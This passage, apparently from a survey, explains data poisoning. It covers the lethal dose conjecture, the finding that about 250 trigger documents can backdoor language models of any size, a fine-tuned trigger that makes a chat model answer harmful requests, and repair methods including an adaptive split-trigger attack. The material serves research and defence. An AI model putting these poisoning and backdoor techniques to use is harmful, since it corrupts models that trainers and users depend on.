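
Wang and colleagues propose a general rule for how much poison any defence could withstand. Suppose that the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean samples to classify a given input reliably. Their *lethal dose conjecture* is that, with a training set of $N$ items, every defence fails once the number of poisoned items exceeds something on the order of

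$$\frac{N}{n}.$$

The intuition is that if $N/n$ of the $N$ items are poisoned, a random sample of $n$ items contains one poisoned item on average. The trainer then can't rely on finding enough clean items to learn from. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove items.

One of the cases that Wang and colleagues prove can be illustrated with 1,000 different pictures, each with a label that reveals nothing about the labels of the others. A learner can only memorise them. To be reasonably sure of having seen one particular picture, it needs on the order of 1,000 random samples, so $n$ is about 1,000. A training set of $N = 50{,}000$ samples contains about $N/n = 50$ copies of that picture. An attacker who changes the label on all 50 controls everything the trainer can learn about the picture. Changing 25 would already leave the labels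 evenly split, which is consistent with the conjecture because it gives only the order of magnitude.

A training set can withstand more poison when the task is easier to learn. If 100 samples were enough to learn the task, the same 50,000 items could withstand about 500 poisoned ones, compared with about 10 if the task took 5,000 samples.

If the conjecture is right, no defence can beat Deep Partition Aggregation by more than a constant factor, provided that each part's model learns as efficiently as possible. Trainers could then improve their defences by finding methods that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on more varied, automatically altered copies of the images. The vote could then withstand twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and three times as much on a set of traffic signs, at about the same accuracy.

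The proof of the conjecture covers only three simplified kinds of task. The conjecture treats each input separately, so it does not give the amount of poison needed to ruin a model across all inputs. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may make indiscriminate attacks look more powerful than they are, since the poison that changes the answer for one input may not change it for another.

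### Why a trigger needs so few poisoned items

Like a data owner, an attacker who wants to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs needs more poison as the amount of clean data grows, because the clean data offsets the poison's effect.

A trigger avoids competition with the clean data. If the attacker picks a phrase that nobody else uses, the clean data contains no examples of how to respond to it. The model can learn the trigger along with everything in the clean data, so the attacker only has to supply enough examples to teach it one additional rule.

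In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured how few poisoned images an attacker needs on CIFAR-10. They stamped a small patch on some training images and gave those images the label of the attacker's choice. With five such images, the patch made the model give that label 69% of the time, and with 20, 99% of the time. When the attacker had to leave the labels correct, 750 images produced the chosen label only 60% of the time. A model can already classify correctly labelled images by their content, so training on them probably does less to make it rely on the patch.

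Very few examples can also poison a language model, even when it trains on a lot of clean text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, the amount of training text was proportional to model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

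The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents and did not work with 100. The number needed hardly changed, although the share of the training text that 250 documents made up fell by a factor of more than 20, from 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model to 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

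The attacker in the gibberish experiments needed no surrogate model and had to know only that the clean data was ordinary text. Keeping the training data secret would therefore not have stopped this attack.

The lethal dose conjecture, which holds that a larger training set can withstand more poison, describes the best possible defence. Souly and colleagues trained their models with no defence, so their finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough does not contradict it. A vote among many models trained on separate parts of the text might withstand more poison as the text grows, but each model would be much weaker.

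The result is a limited estimate of the danger. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more examples. In a related test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the triggers would still work after the additional training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

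A trainer could try to remove the poison before training. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can realistically inspect every item in a modern training set, so the trainer would have to rely on automatic filters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that filtering the data is not enough to stop every poisoning attack on language models.

### Repairing a model with a small trusted set

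Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and to repair the model afterwards. Lukas and Kerschbaum proposed a method for this in 2023, when several others already existed. In their setting, the trainer has a small set of images known to be clean, but too few to train a good model from scratch.

The trainer copies the poisoned model and trains the copy on the trusted images to classify them correctly, keep its parameters close to the original's, and make its internal description of each class as different as possible from the original's. Training on these images preserves the model's ordinary abilities as the descriptions change, but because the images contain no trigger, nothing preserves its response to the trigger.

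Lukas and Kerschbaum counted a model as repaired if the trigger then worked no more than 5% of the time. They achieved this against six existing attacks, using 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% on ImageNet (about 31,000). The repair lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, but only because they stopped it whenever accuracy fell further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about one point when the attacker had poisoned 10 images and by nearly two when the attacker had poisoned 2,000.

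Larger models were harder to repair. Completely removing a trigger from CLIP lowered its accuracy by up to eight points when the trusted images equalled 1% of the training data. The method could still reliably detect that someone had tampered with CLIP, and a trainer who knows this can discard or retrain the model.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed an attack against their own repair. The attack splits the trigger into eight pieces and puts one in each poisoned image. Once the model is in use, the attacker shows it several pieces together. The repair weakened the model's response to each piece without removing it, so the combined trigger still worked at least 35% of the time, even when the trusted set was 5% of the training data. But the attack was easy to detect, and none of the attacks they tested was both hard to detect and hard to repair.
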